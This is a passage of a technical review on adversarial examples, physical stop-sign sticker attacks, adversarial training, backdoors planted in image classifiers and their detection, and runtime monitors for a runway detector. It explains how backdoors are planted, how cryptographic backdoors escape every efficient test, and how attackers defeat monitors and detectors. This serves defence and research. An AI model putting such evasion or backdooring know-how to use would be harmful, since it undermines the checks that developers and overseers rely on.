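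They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. For two classes, with the label *y* equal to +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

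Suppose two features are scored so that positive values indicate the correct label. One measures ear shape and averages 2, and the other measures a faint texture and averages 0.3. If an attacker can shift either by 0.5, the ear-shape average stays positive, at 1.5, but the texture average becomes negative, at −0.2, so the texture is useful but not robust.

To test whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrong to people:

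1. They took the CIFAR-10 training photographs and picked a new label for each at random.
2. They altered each photograph slightly, so that an ordinary network gave it the new label.
3. They trained a second network on the altered photographs with the new labels.
4. They tested the second network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

A photograph in this set might be labelled "ship" even though a person would see only a dog. Yet the second network labelled 63.3% of the ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, all photographs of the same class got the same wrong label. A network that learned the visible shapes would then have answered wrongly, but accuracy on the test photographs was still 43.7%.

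These results suggest that adversarial changes are more than meaningless noise, because a network could not learn to recognise real dogs from noise alone. They also suggest why altered images transfer between networks, since two networks trained on similar photographs will tend to learn the same faint patterns. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the stricter set, the designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by images altered to fool ResNet-50.

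*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* had reached a related conclusion in 2018, that networks are most vulnerable to changes along the same directions they use to classify. The faint patterns resemble shortcuts, but they keep predicting the label in ordinary photographs until somebody tampers with them, whereas a copyright tag stops predicting "horse" as soon as the photographs come from somewhere else.

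The feature account does not cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran had made adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a second network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if the faint patterns were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general descriptions of images from them alone.

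*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these patterns are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, which are highly predictive but easy to disturb.

A recent geometric account connects adversarial examples with the static that AlexNet labelled confidently. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied all the images that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of a class vary mainly in about 10 independent directions, but the images that an ordinary network confidently labels as that class vary in about 3,060. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every image, so a small change to a photograph of a dog can produce an image that the network confidently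 labels "cat".

Salvatore and colleagues predicted that networks with fewer such directions would be harder to fool, and they found this pattern across 18 networks. This is a correlation, so reducing the number of directions might not by itself make a network robust. Even the most robust of the 18 accepted far more kinds of image than people would.

### Stickers on a stop sign

A change of one brightness step is of little use on a street, because a camera may not register it and the view changes as the car moves. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues tested larger changes that resemble graffiti. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it as a 45 mph speed limit. The classifier did so in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames recorded from a moving car.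 The stickers are visible, like the written words that mislead CLIP, but a driver would probably take them for vandalism.

The researchers had built the classifier and had full access to it. It also received pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a car's software first has to find the sign in the scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a reply to the study, disputed the practical threat on these grounds. Eykholt's group then extended its method to the YOLO detector.

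Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such results hold for cars sold to the public. They borrowed or rented four recent cars from popular brands and used three published attacks to try to keep them from detecting stop signs and 25 mph signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so they prepared the stickers using publicly available models. They tested each combination of car, sign and attack three times.

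Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked. The other two worked every time, both on stop signs and both on the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models.

Part of the reason may be that cars store the signs they detect. In three of the four models, a sign detected for only a second stayed in memory until the car passed the spot, even if the sign had been out of view for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the system could detect it. If the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each of ten such moments, it hides the sign only 35% of the time. Memory makes it easier to create a false sign, because one success is enough. With an independent 10% chance at each of ten moments, that attack succeeds 65% of the time.

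Memory of signs cannot fully explain the results. The one car without it resisted all six attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on it, and the car that failed twice has this memory. Differences between the cars' software and the public models probably matter too.

The tests also took place at 5 mph, the car park's speed limit. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with under 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the cars had unusually long to detect it. The study is evidence that these attacks rarely succeed on these cars, but it did not test false signs, and an attacker who obtained a car's software could succeed more often.

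### Training on altered images

The most successful defence is adversarial training, which uses altered images as training examples. For each training image, the software searches for a small change that increases the network's error, and then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the correct label anyway. With *L* as the error, θ as the weights and ε as the largest permitted change, the aim is

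$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The search for altered images has to run again as the weights change, so training takes much more computation. According to the feature account, training on these images stops the network from relying on faint patterns, because the alterations make those patterns point to the wrong label.

In an early test by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut a digit network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size made almost no difference. When the adversarially trained network made mistakes, its average confidence was still 81.4%, so a cut-off on softmax confidence would have missed many of them.

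Researchers compare defences on a public leaderboard called RobustBench, which tests each network against a standard set of strong attacks. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network labels it correctly and none of the attacks changes the label. The result is an upper limit, because a better attack may succeed on more images. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence. One such attack lowered a network's measured robust accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%.

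On its main leaderboards, attacks may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range:

| Network | Images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry | CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Best entry | CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The first three rows come from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table and the last from its CIFAR-100 table. The best CIFAR-10 entry dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it in first place. An attacker could change that model's answer on about a fifth of the photographs it normally labels correctly.

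The table understates how much ordinary accuracy is lost by making a network robust. Its best entry loses only 1.1 percentage points, but that network is much larger than the ordinary one above it and was trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust networks with ordinary networks of the same design and found average losses of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100 for changes of up to 8/255, and 8.5 on ImageNet, where the permitted change was half as large.

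Whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If all errors are equally harmful, the 2018 network beats the ordinary one only when attackers have altered more than about 15% of the images. For the best entry, the threshold is about 1.5%. A system that attackers rarely target may be better off with the ordinary network, unless a single successful attack could do great harm.

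In *Malevolent Machine Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, Andrew Ilyas suggests that the lower figure that results from this training may be a more realistic measure of performance for anyone who expects a network to recognise images as people do. The article also reports evidence that the training has another drawback, as the networks seem more likely to give completely different images the same label.

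### Turning a detector into a classifier

Researchers have proposed detectors that reject altered images, which seems easier than making classifiers robust. Many of these detectors failed when tested against attackers who knew about them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a theorem that gives reason to doubt large claims for a detector even before it is tested.

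The theorem concerns a detector that either labels an image or rejects it. For a given image, the detector is robust at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Anyone who has such a detector can use it to build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the image. If it gives a label, use that label.
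2. If it rejects the image, search all the images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use the label it gives to that one.

Suppose the detector is robust at distance 8 for a photograph of a stop sign, and an attacker changes the photograph by 4. If the detector labels the altered photograph, the label is correct, because 4 is less than 8. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within distance 4 of the altered photograph. It will find one that the detector accepts, because the original photograph is in range. Any image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original, so the detector labels it "stop sign".

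Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender repeats each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

The search makes the classifier impractical. Even with only three options for each of 150,528 inputs (lower, unchanged or higher), the number of images to check has more than 71,000 digits. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that data, not computing power, seems to limit robustness. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but robust accuracy is much lower on new images.

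A claim about detection therefore implies a claim about classification, which other researchers can compare with known results. One CIFAR-10 detector missed at most 19% of altered images and raised false alarms on at most 20% of ordinary ones, and its network mislabelled 5%. Even if these failures never overlapped, the system would be robust on at least 100 − 19 − 20 − 5 = 56% of images. Changes were allowed up to a straight-line distance of 4, so the theorem implies that a classifier exists with 56% robust accuracy at distance 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that distance.

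He checked 14 published detectors in this way, including one meant to catch both unfamiliar images and attacks. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The tests probably used attacks that were too weak, since most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against a fixed set of attacks. This is more likely than an unreported breakthrough in classification. Researchers still propose detectors, as in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025), and the same check applies to any detector with published results for a stated distance.

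The theorem does not rule out robust detection. People recognise slightly altered photographs, so robust classification is possible. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. That detector is also slow, and it rejects or mislabels every ordinary image on which the classifier is not robust. A detector built from the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench would resist changes of up to 16/255 but correctly label only about 74% of unaltered photographs.

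The theorem also doesn't establish that a practical detector can be turned into a practical classifier. Detection might be easier in practice because the conversion could require an impossibly long search. The best mathematically guaranteed results show little sign of such an advantage. One classifier had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4/255, and one detector had 37% for changes of up to 8/255, almost exactly as the theorem would suggest.

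The theorem has a larger gap for stickers. Its proof relies on adding two distances, but researchers usually measure a sticker by the area it covers, and areas do not add up in the required way. The theorem therefore does not show how well a monitor could detect the stickers on a stop sign.

### Monitors that face an opponent

An attacker can choose an image because the monitor accepts it, whereas fog does not become harder to detect when a car has a fog monitor. A detection rate measured on a fixed set of altered images may therefore not hold for the images an attacker uses.

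Suppose a monitor detects 95% of the altered images in a test. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one image past it. If the attacker can see which attempts succeed, they can reuse a successful image, and the monitor will miss it every time. Detection rate and AUROC share a weakness here, because both average over the test images and an attacker needs only one that works.

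Evaluators should measure worst-case performance, which is the share of images that the system labels correctly and for which no permitted change produces a wrong label that the monitor accepts. They can only estimate this share, by having people who know how the monitor works try to defeat it. A monitor that fails this test may still catch attackers who don't know about it, but its detection rate against them should not count as protection against attackers who do.

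Information from outside the image is harder for an attacker to control. If stickers make the classifier label a stop sign as a 45 mph limit, a car that checks each sign against a stored map can detect the mismatch. The map may be out of date, so a mismatch is better treated as a reason to slow down than as proof of an attack.

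## Hidden triggers planted in training

Someone who can influence a network's training can plant a backdoor in it instead of searching for weaknesses afterwards. A network with a backdoor works normally until an image contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and then gives the label the attacker wants. One trigger works on many images, whereas the small changes from the previous section usually have to suit a particular image. The attacker might contribute training data, train the network for a customer, or publish a finished model for others to download.

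### A stop sign with a yellow square

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors in a system that finds US traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They made three versions, each with a different trigger about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. Each trigger was meant to make the system classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The table compares these versions with one trained without a backdoor.

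| Test | Honest model | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all signs, no trigger | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on speed limits, no trigger | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Stop signs with the trigger labelled as speed limits | not reported | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

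A sticker can also cause errors in a model without a backdoor, because it covers part of the sign. A second experiment used a trigger meant to produce any wrong label. The trigger, a yellow square, lowered average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% in the model without a backdoor and from 86.4% to 1.3% in the backdoored model. Almost all of the second drop therefore came from the backdoor.

### Why a test set misses the trigger

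A buyer usually tests a model on images that the supplier has never seen and accepts the model if it is accurate enough. None of those images contains the trigger, so the test measures only the model's normal behaviour. A larger test set of the same kind would also lack the trigger.

Accuracy on speed-limit signs was 4 to 12 percentage points lower in the backdoored models, which might have alerted a buyer. But the buyer would need a clean model for comparison, and someone who already had one would have little reason to buy another.

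Searching for a trigger by trial and error is impractical without some guidance. Even if the buyer knows that the trigger is a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, each black or white, on a 32 by 32 image, there are 65,536 possible patches and 841 positions for each, or about 55 million combinations. Allowing colours, other shapes and other sizes makes the number far larger.

Partial retraining doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model for US traffic signs, kept its early layers and retrained the last three on clean photographs of Swedish signs, as a customer adapting a downloaded model might do. On ordinary Swedish signs, the retrained model was slightly more accurate than one adapted from a model without a backdoor (74.9% against 72.7%). With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other model still reached 70.2%. Some units in the retained layers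 had learned to respond only to the trigger, and they still did so in the new model.

### Searching for a suspiciously small change

One way to find a backdoor is to look for the change it makes possible. Turning every kind of traffic sign into a speed limit normally means repainting a large part of each image. If a backdoor exists, a small patch is enough. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, use this difference to test a finished model:

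1. Pick a label and search for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to more than 99% of a set of clean images.
2. Repeat the search for every label.
3. Compare the sizes of the patches and flag any label whose patch is unusually small.

For the first step, the software adjusts a pattern of colours Δ and a mask *m*, which sets how far the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For a candidate label *t*, it minimises

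$$\ell\big(t,\; f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over the clean images *x*. The first term is large when the model *f* gives a label other than *t*. The second is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how much the size counts.

In the third step, Neural Cleanse judges whether a patch is unusually small by comparing its size with the median. Suppose a model has seven labels and the patches cover 16, 60, 66, 70, 74, 80 and 85 pixels. The median is 70. The distances from it are 54, 10, 4, 0, 4, 10 and 15, and the median of those distances is 10. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, then divides each distance by the result, 14.8. The first label gets an anomaly index of 54 / 14.8 = 3.6, and the label with the next smallest patch gets 0.7. Neural Cleanse treats any patch smaller than the median with an index above 2 as a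 sign of a backdoor.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and their clean versions were all below 2. For the traffic-sign model, the search recovered a patch in the right place and of almost the right size (14.7 pixels, compared with 16). For one face model, it found a patch of 311 pixels elsewhere in the image, while the real trigger covered 3,481. Both patches set off the backdoor, so a defender who blocks only the recovered patch may leave the attacker's trigger working.

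The method also flagged some labels that nobody had tampered with, including 23 in a model that recognised 1,283 faces. Searching all of that model's labels took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and dropping unpromising labels early cut this to 1.3 hours. For the largest models in the study, a full search could take 17 days.

Neural Cleanse needs the model's weights and some correctly labelled clean images, but not the training data. It also assumes that most labels are free of backdoors and that a small patch works on nearly every image, so an attacker can try to defeat it with a trigger that breaks the second assumption.

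### Poisoned images in the training data

A developer who trains a network on data from elsewhere can look for the backdoor in the data instead. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) studies attacks that add images with a trigger and a false label to the training set. For example, some of the images labelled "bird" might really be aeroplanes with a coloured pixel. Photographs vary so widely that the raw pixels are not enough to separate these images from the real birds. But the trigger predicts the label very well, so training strengthens the network's response to it, and the two groups become easier to separate in the later layers.

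The method works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, record the activations of all its training images in a late layer and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction along which these activations vary most.
4. Score each image by the square of its position along that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

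Suppose 10% of the "bird" images are poisoned. In both groups the activations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the centres of the groups are 8 apart. Along the line joining the centres, the variance of all the images together is

$$1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 8^2 = 6.76$$

In every other direction it is 1, so the third step picks out that line. The overall average lies 0.8 from the clean centre and 7.2 from the poisoned one. A typical clean image therefore scores about 0.8² = 0.6, and a typical poisoned image about 7.2² = 52.

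Tran and colleagues prove that the groups separate well when the squared distance between their centres is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² limits the variance within each group. In the example, the squared distance is 64, just above the threshold of 60. If only 1% of the images were poisoned, the threshold would rise to 600, so a smaller share of poisoned images can be harder to find.

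In the 16 main tests on CIFAR-10, the trigger produced the attacker's label on 74% to 99.9% of test images before filtering. In every test, filtering brought that rate to within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The filter removed every poisoned image in nine of the tests. In another it missed 57, but the trigger's success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, so a filter can work without removing every poisoned image.

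The method can also fail completely. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on an attack designed to give poisoned images activations similar to those of clean ones. The method was told which label to examine and could flag 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images. Picking 135 images at random would have found about 17, so the direction the method chose was worse than random selection for those pairs.

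### Checking single images in use

Some runtime checks work even for a customer who can only send images to a model and read its answers, without access to the weights or training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes one such check, STRIP, which superimposes other images on the incoming one and measures how much the model's answers vary. STRIP assumes that a trigger overrides everything else in the picture.

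A simplified version shows the idea. The monitor blends a photograph of a stop sign with ten others and counts the labels. For an ordinary photograph it might get "stop" four times, "speed limit" three times and "warning" three times. The entropy, which measures how scattered the answers are, is

$$-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k = 1.57$$

If the photograph contains a trigger that survives the blending, all ten predictions may be "speed limit", which gives an entropy of 0. The method flags any input whose entropy is unusually low.

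Each runtime check requires running the model several times, which slows the system down. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that these checks also cause false alarms and that input-aware and transformation-robust triggers can evade them.

An alarm also doesn't settle what the system should do next. A car can't simply ignore a traffic sign because the photograph looks suspicious. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) therefore try to recover the correct label. They found that a trigger often shifts the activations of different images in roughly the same direction. Their method estimates this shift and subtracts it. If triggered images have average activations of (5, 2) in some layer and clean versions of the same images have (1, 2), the shift is (4, 0). A new triggered image at (6, 3) then becomes (2,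 3), and the remaining layers process the corrected values.

In a test with seven kinds of attack, the best layer brought accuracy on triggered images to within 1% of normal in more than half the cases. The worst result was 84.1%, for a traffic-sign model that normally reached 97.5%. These figures are optimistic for a defender who has just deployed a model, because Ahlers and colleagues used 100 pairs of images with and without the known trigger to estimate each shift. They also propose a version for unknown triggers, but it still needs examples of triggered images.

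The three approaches suit people with different kinds of access:

| Defence | What it needs | When it runs | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | weights and clean labelled images | before use | a suspicious label and a working trigger |
| Spectral signatures | training data and the means to train a network | before use | suspicious training images |
| STRIP | queries and some images to blend | during use | a suspicious image |

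### Results across many attacks

Between 2020 and the mid-2020s, the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme called TrojAI to develop tests for backdoors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology helped run a series of challenges in which research teams received a mixture of clean and backdoored models and had to tell them apart. The first challenge, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later ones covered object detectors, language models and other systems, and by 2024 teams also had to repair models in some challenges.

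The programme's final report, by Reese and colleagues, compares two main strategies. Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical oddities without running images through the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for reference, but is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, takes far more computation and was "arguably the most successful approach" in the challenges, especially on larger models.

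Weaknesses that nobody planted complicate both strategies. TrojAI's researchers call these "natural trojans", which arise when a network learns a shortcut from ordinary data. If a small pattern sends most images to one label, a trigger search may flag the model even though its supplier is honest. Reese and colleagues propose checking whether detectors raise more false alarms on clean models with many such weaknesses, but leave that test to future work. Whether a weakness was planted may matter less to a buyer than to an investigator, since an attacker can exploit either kind.

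More recent tests show how much detection depends on the kind of trigger. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, compared four detectors on eight attacks and four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Neural Cleanse correctly classified 64% of the models as clean or backdoored. ABS, which stimulates individual units, reached 73%, and FeatuRE, which searches for triggers in the activations, reached 75%. The older methods' errors were mostly backdoored models classified as clean, particularly for the attacks called SIG, Refool and WaNet. Neural Cleanse's perfect score on its original six models was therefore a poor predictor of its performance against newer attacks.

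Pasini and colleagues' own method, MIST, averaged 95%. It applies when a developer updates a trusted model with new data that might be poisoned. The developer first simulates 15 harmless updates and records how much each one changes the distribution of values in a late layer. If the real update changes that distribution much more, MIST raises an alarm. It requires only clean images and no assumptions about what the trigger looks like.

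The comparison favours MIST, because it uses a trusted earlier version of the model and the other three methods do not. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger has no such version, so they can't use MIST. Its accuracy varied between image sets, from 100% on the traffic signs to 86% on faces, and Pasini and colleagues found that the average fell to 89% when another clean update came between the reference and the suspect model. All the tests used a fairly small network, ResNet-18, so they don't show how well MIST would work on much larger ones.

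Abbasi and colleagues find a similar pattern in their survey of the wider literature. Filtering the data and reconstructing triggers both work well against a reusable patch, but less well against input-aware and sample-specific triggers, backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights, and backdoors inherited from a compromised pre-trained model.

Some backdoors are built into a network's structure, meaning the way its layers connect, rather than its data or weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys these attacks. In one study it describes, researchers replaced all of a model's weights with fresh ones and trained it again on clean ImageNet photographs. A trigger built into the structure still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a BadNets backdoor. Full retraining is thus a good remedy for ordinary backdoors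 like BadNets, unlike the partial retraining on Swedish signs, but only if the developer also trusts the network's structure.

Manual review may miss a suspicious structure. In a user study, only 37% of the professional reviewers spotted the added part. Automated scanning covers more models. One scanner examined 4.47 million model versions on the Hugging Face repository and flagged about 352,000 issues in 51,700 models, though that count includes many kinds of security problem. Some of the models contain structures that resemble backdoors, but Childress and colleagues know of no public analysis showing that anyone can trigger them.

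### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors can't solve the whole problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. They call a backdoor undetectable if, for every efficient test *A*, the difference

$$\big|\Pr[A(\text{backdoored model}) = \text{alarm}] - \Pr[A(\text{clean model}) = \text{alarm}]\big|$$

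is negligible. Efficient means that the running time doesn't explode as the model grows. If such a test raises an alarm on 5% of clean models, it will also raise one on almost exactly 5% of the backdoored ones. It has an AUROC of about 0.5, and changing the threshold doesn't help.

The first theorem applies to any classifier, but only to testers who send it images and read its outputs. The backdoor relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. No efficient tester without the key can find even one image on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The attacker, who has the key, can slightly alter any image to get the label they want. Someone who has seen many of these altered images still can't make a new one, whereas anyone who sees the yellow square on a stop sign can copy it.

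More testing doesn't help, as a rough calculation shows. If a backdoor responds only to one secret 128-bit pattern, a tester who tried a billion patterns a second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding it.

The second theorem shows that the backdoor stays hidden even when the tester also has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. The proof covers networks with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen units, and other models much simpler than those in this report. It assumes that certain mathematical problems, some of which also underlie modern encryption, are hard to solve.

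Neither result shows that a backdoor in an image classifier like ResNet-50 can escape every efficient test of its weights. Neural Cleanse and spectral signatures have detected simpler attacks, which shows that many real backdoors leave traces. But a clean result from these tools doesn't prove that a model from an untrusted supplier is free of backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses such a model has to accept the risk of one.

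The same reasoning limits how well anyone can certify that a model is robust. A supplier could deliver a model that no efficient test can distinguish from one that resists small changes to an image, even though the supplier can make it mislabel any image.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may still be possible to remove a backdoor that can't be detected. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

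Their approach builds on an older way to correct unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but somebody has made it give a wrong answer to 27 + 58. Instead of asking that question, the user picks a random number, say 41, and asks for three other results:

1. 27 + 41, which is 68
2. 58 − 41, which is 17
3. 68 + 17, which is 85.

The answer is right, and the program never received the question that would have triggered the fault. If the program also gets a random 15% of questions wrong, all three steps succeed about 61% of the time. The user can reduce the error rate to about 1% or less, without looking for the fault, by repeating the procedure 101 times with new random numbers and taking the most common answer.

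This works because the answer to one addition question follows from the answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for prediction tasks in which the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain rules on yes-or-no inputs, such as small decision trees. These conditions apply only to the true answers. An attacker may have built the suspect model in any way, as long as it is accurate on average. The defender only needs to query the model, although some versions of the method also use a few correctly labelled examples.

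Image classification doesn't obviously meet these conditions. No one knows a formula that gives the label of one photograph from the labels of a few random others. Taking a vote over noisy copies of the image doesn't replace such a formula, because the copies all stay close to the original and an attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood. The result therefore proves that, for some tasks, a backdoor can be removed without being detected, but it is not yet a tool for cleaning image classifiers. Reese and colleagues still describe complete removal as unsolved in practice, because traces of a backdoor may remain and repairs can damage normal performance.

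### Checking the model before use

A backdoor is always present in the model, even if no trigger appears for years, whereas fog affects only the image and the classifier may work normally again a minute later. A monitor that watches the inputs cannot detect a backdoor until an attacker uses the trigger, so any earlier alarm is false. When the trigger does appear, the monitor must catch it immediately.

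Most of the effort should therefore go into checks before use, and the right ones depend on what the developer receives:

- With outside data, the developer can record where each image came from, filter the training set and keep a trusted model against which to compare updates.
- With a finished model, the developer can search for triggers, inspect the structure and compare its answers with those of a model from an unrelated supplier.
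- With access only to queries, the developer can do little beyond choosing a trustworthy supplier and adding runtime checks.

A cryptographic fingerprint of the model file can show that nobody has changed it since the supplier released it, but it gives no protection if the supplier planted the backdoor or unknowingly used poisoned data. Customers who only rent computing power can in principle get stronger protection by supplying the random numbers themselves and demanding a mathematical proof that the agreed training took place. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training, and it doesn't help a customer who also relies on the supplier's expertise to design the training.

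Runtime alarms are still worth investigating, because one may reveal a trigger that earlier checks missed. An engineer can copy the suspicious pattern from the image that raised the alarm onto many new images from different classes. If the classifier changes its label for most of them to the same class, and an independent model still labels them correctly, the pattern is a working trigger.

One confirmed trigger is enough reason to withdraw the model. Blocking that pattern would leave any others in place, and in the Neural Cleanse tests, quite different patterns set off the same backdoor in the face model. The model's other answers are also suspect, because somebody has tampered with it or, at best, it has a weakness that anybody can now exploit. It is safer to train a replacement with fresh weights, on data and a design that the developer has reason to trust.

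## Three monitors compared on runway detection

A monitor that detects noise may miss a confident mistake on a clear image, but researchers usually measure these abilities on different networks and images. Dario and colleagues ran three kinds of monitor on one network and scored them all the same way, to find out whether different failures need different monitors. The network is an object detector that finds the runway in camera images during landing. It draws a rectangle around each object it finds and gives the rectangle a confidence score.

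### Three definitions of a bad image

One kind of bad image is taken outside the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which engineers intend a system to work. The landing system's ODD covers approaches to a runway with standard markings, inside a cone-shaped region of the sky, in clear daylight and with the whole runway in view. An image taken outside these conditions violates the ODD even if the network finds the runway.

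An image can meet all these conditions and still be out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training data included nothing similar. For example, an image of a desert runway on a clear day would be OOD if every runway in the training data was surrounded by green fields. Dario and colleagues use the term more narrowly than usual, only for images inside the ODD.

Their remaining target is any image the network gets wrong, which they call out of model scope (OMS). This follows the argument by Guérin and colleagues that a monitor should look for errors rather than unfamiliar images. Nobody can list the OMS images in advance, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible image.

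An image can have more than one problem. For example, a photograph taken in thick fog violates the ODD and may also cause an error. Dario and colleagues therefore ran the monitors in series, starting with the two that don't need the network's output.

### Rules, ranges and boxes

The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position against fixed rules. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres), descending at an angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and no more than 4 degrees to either side. Other rules limit how far it can tilt or turn. In flight, these values would come from satellite navigation and motion sensors, but in the experiment they came from data stored with each image. That data did not include the weather, so the monitor could not check for fog.

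People can read and certify such rules, but choosing rules that match the data is hard. Dario and colleagues used a public collection called LARD, and only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images lay inside the landing cone. They discarded the rest, trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways, and validated it on the remaining 1,458, which show five other runways.

The OOD monitor uses only the image, not the network. It measures four properties: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). For each property, it sets a normal range from the training images, leaving out the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. It rejects an image if any value is out of range.

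The OMS monitor uses a method that Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, designed for classifiers:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the activations in a late layer, keeping only images that the network labels correctly.
2. Sort the activations for each label into clusters of similar values.
3. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every unit. These limits form a box.
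4. When a new image arrives, accept the network's label only if the activations lie inside one of that label's boxes.

In one published example, two units have activations of (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39) for the five training images of a class. The box covers the range of each unit, from 0 to 0.04 for the first and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. A new image at (0.10, 0.35) falls outside the box and triggers an alarm. An image at (0.04, 0.39) passes, although no training image had high values for both units at once. Misclassified images can fall inside a box partly because it has empty corners like this one. Grouping the activations into clusters first, and drawing a box around each cluster, makes these corners smaller.

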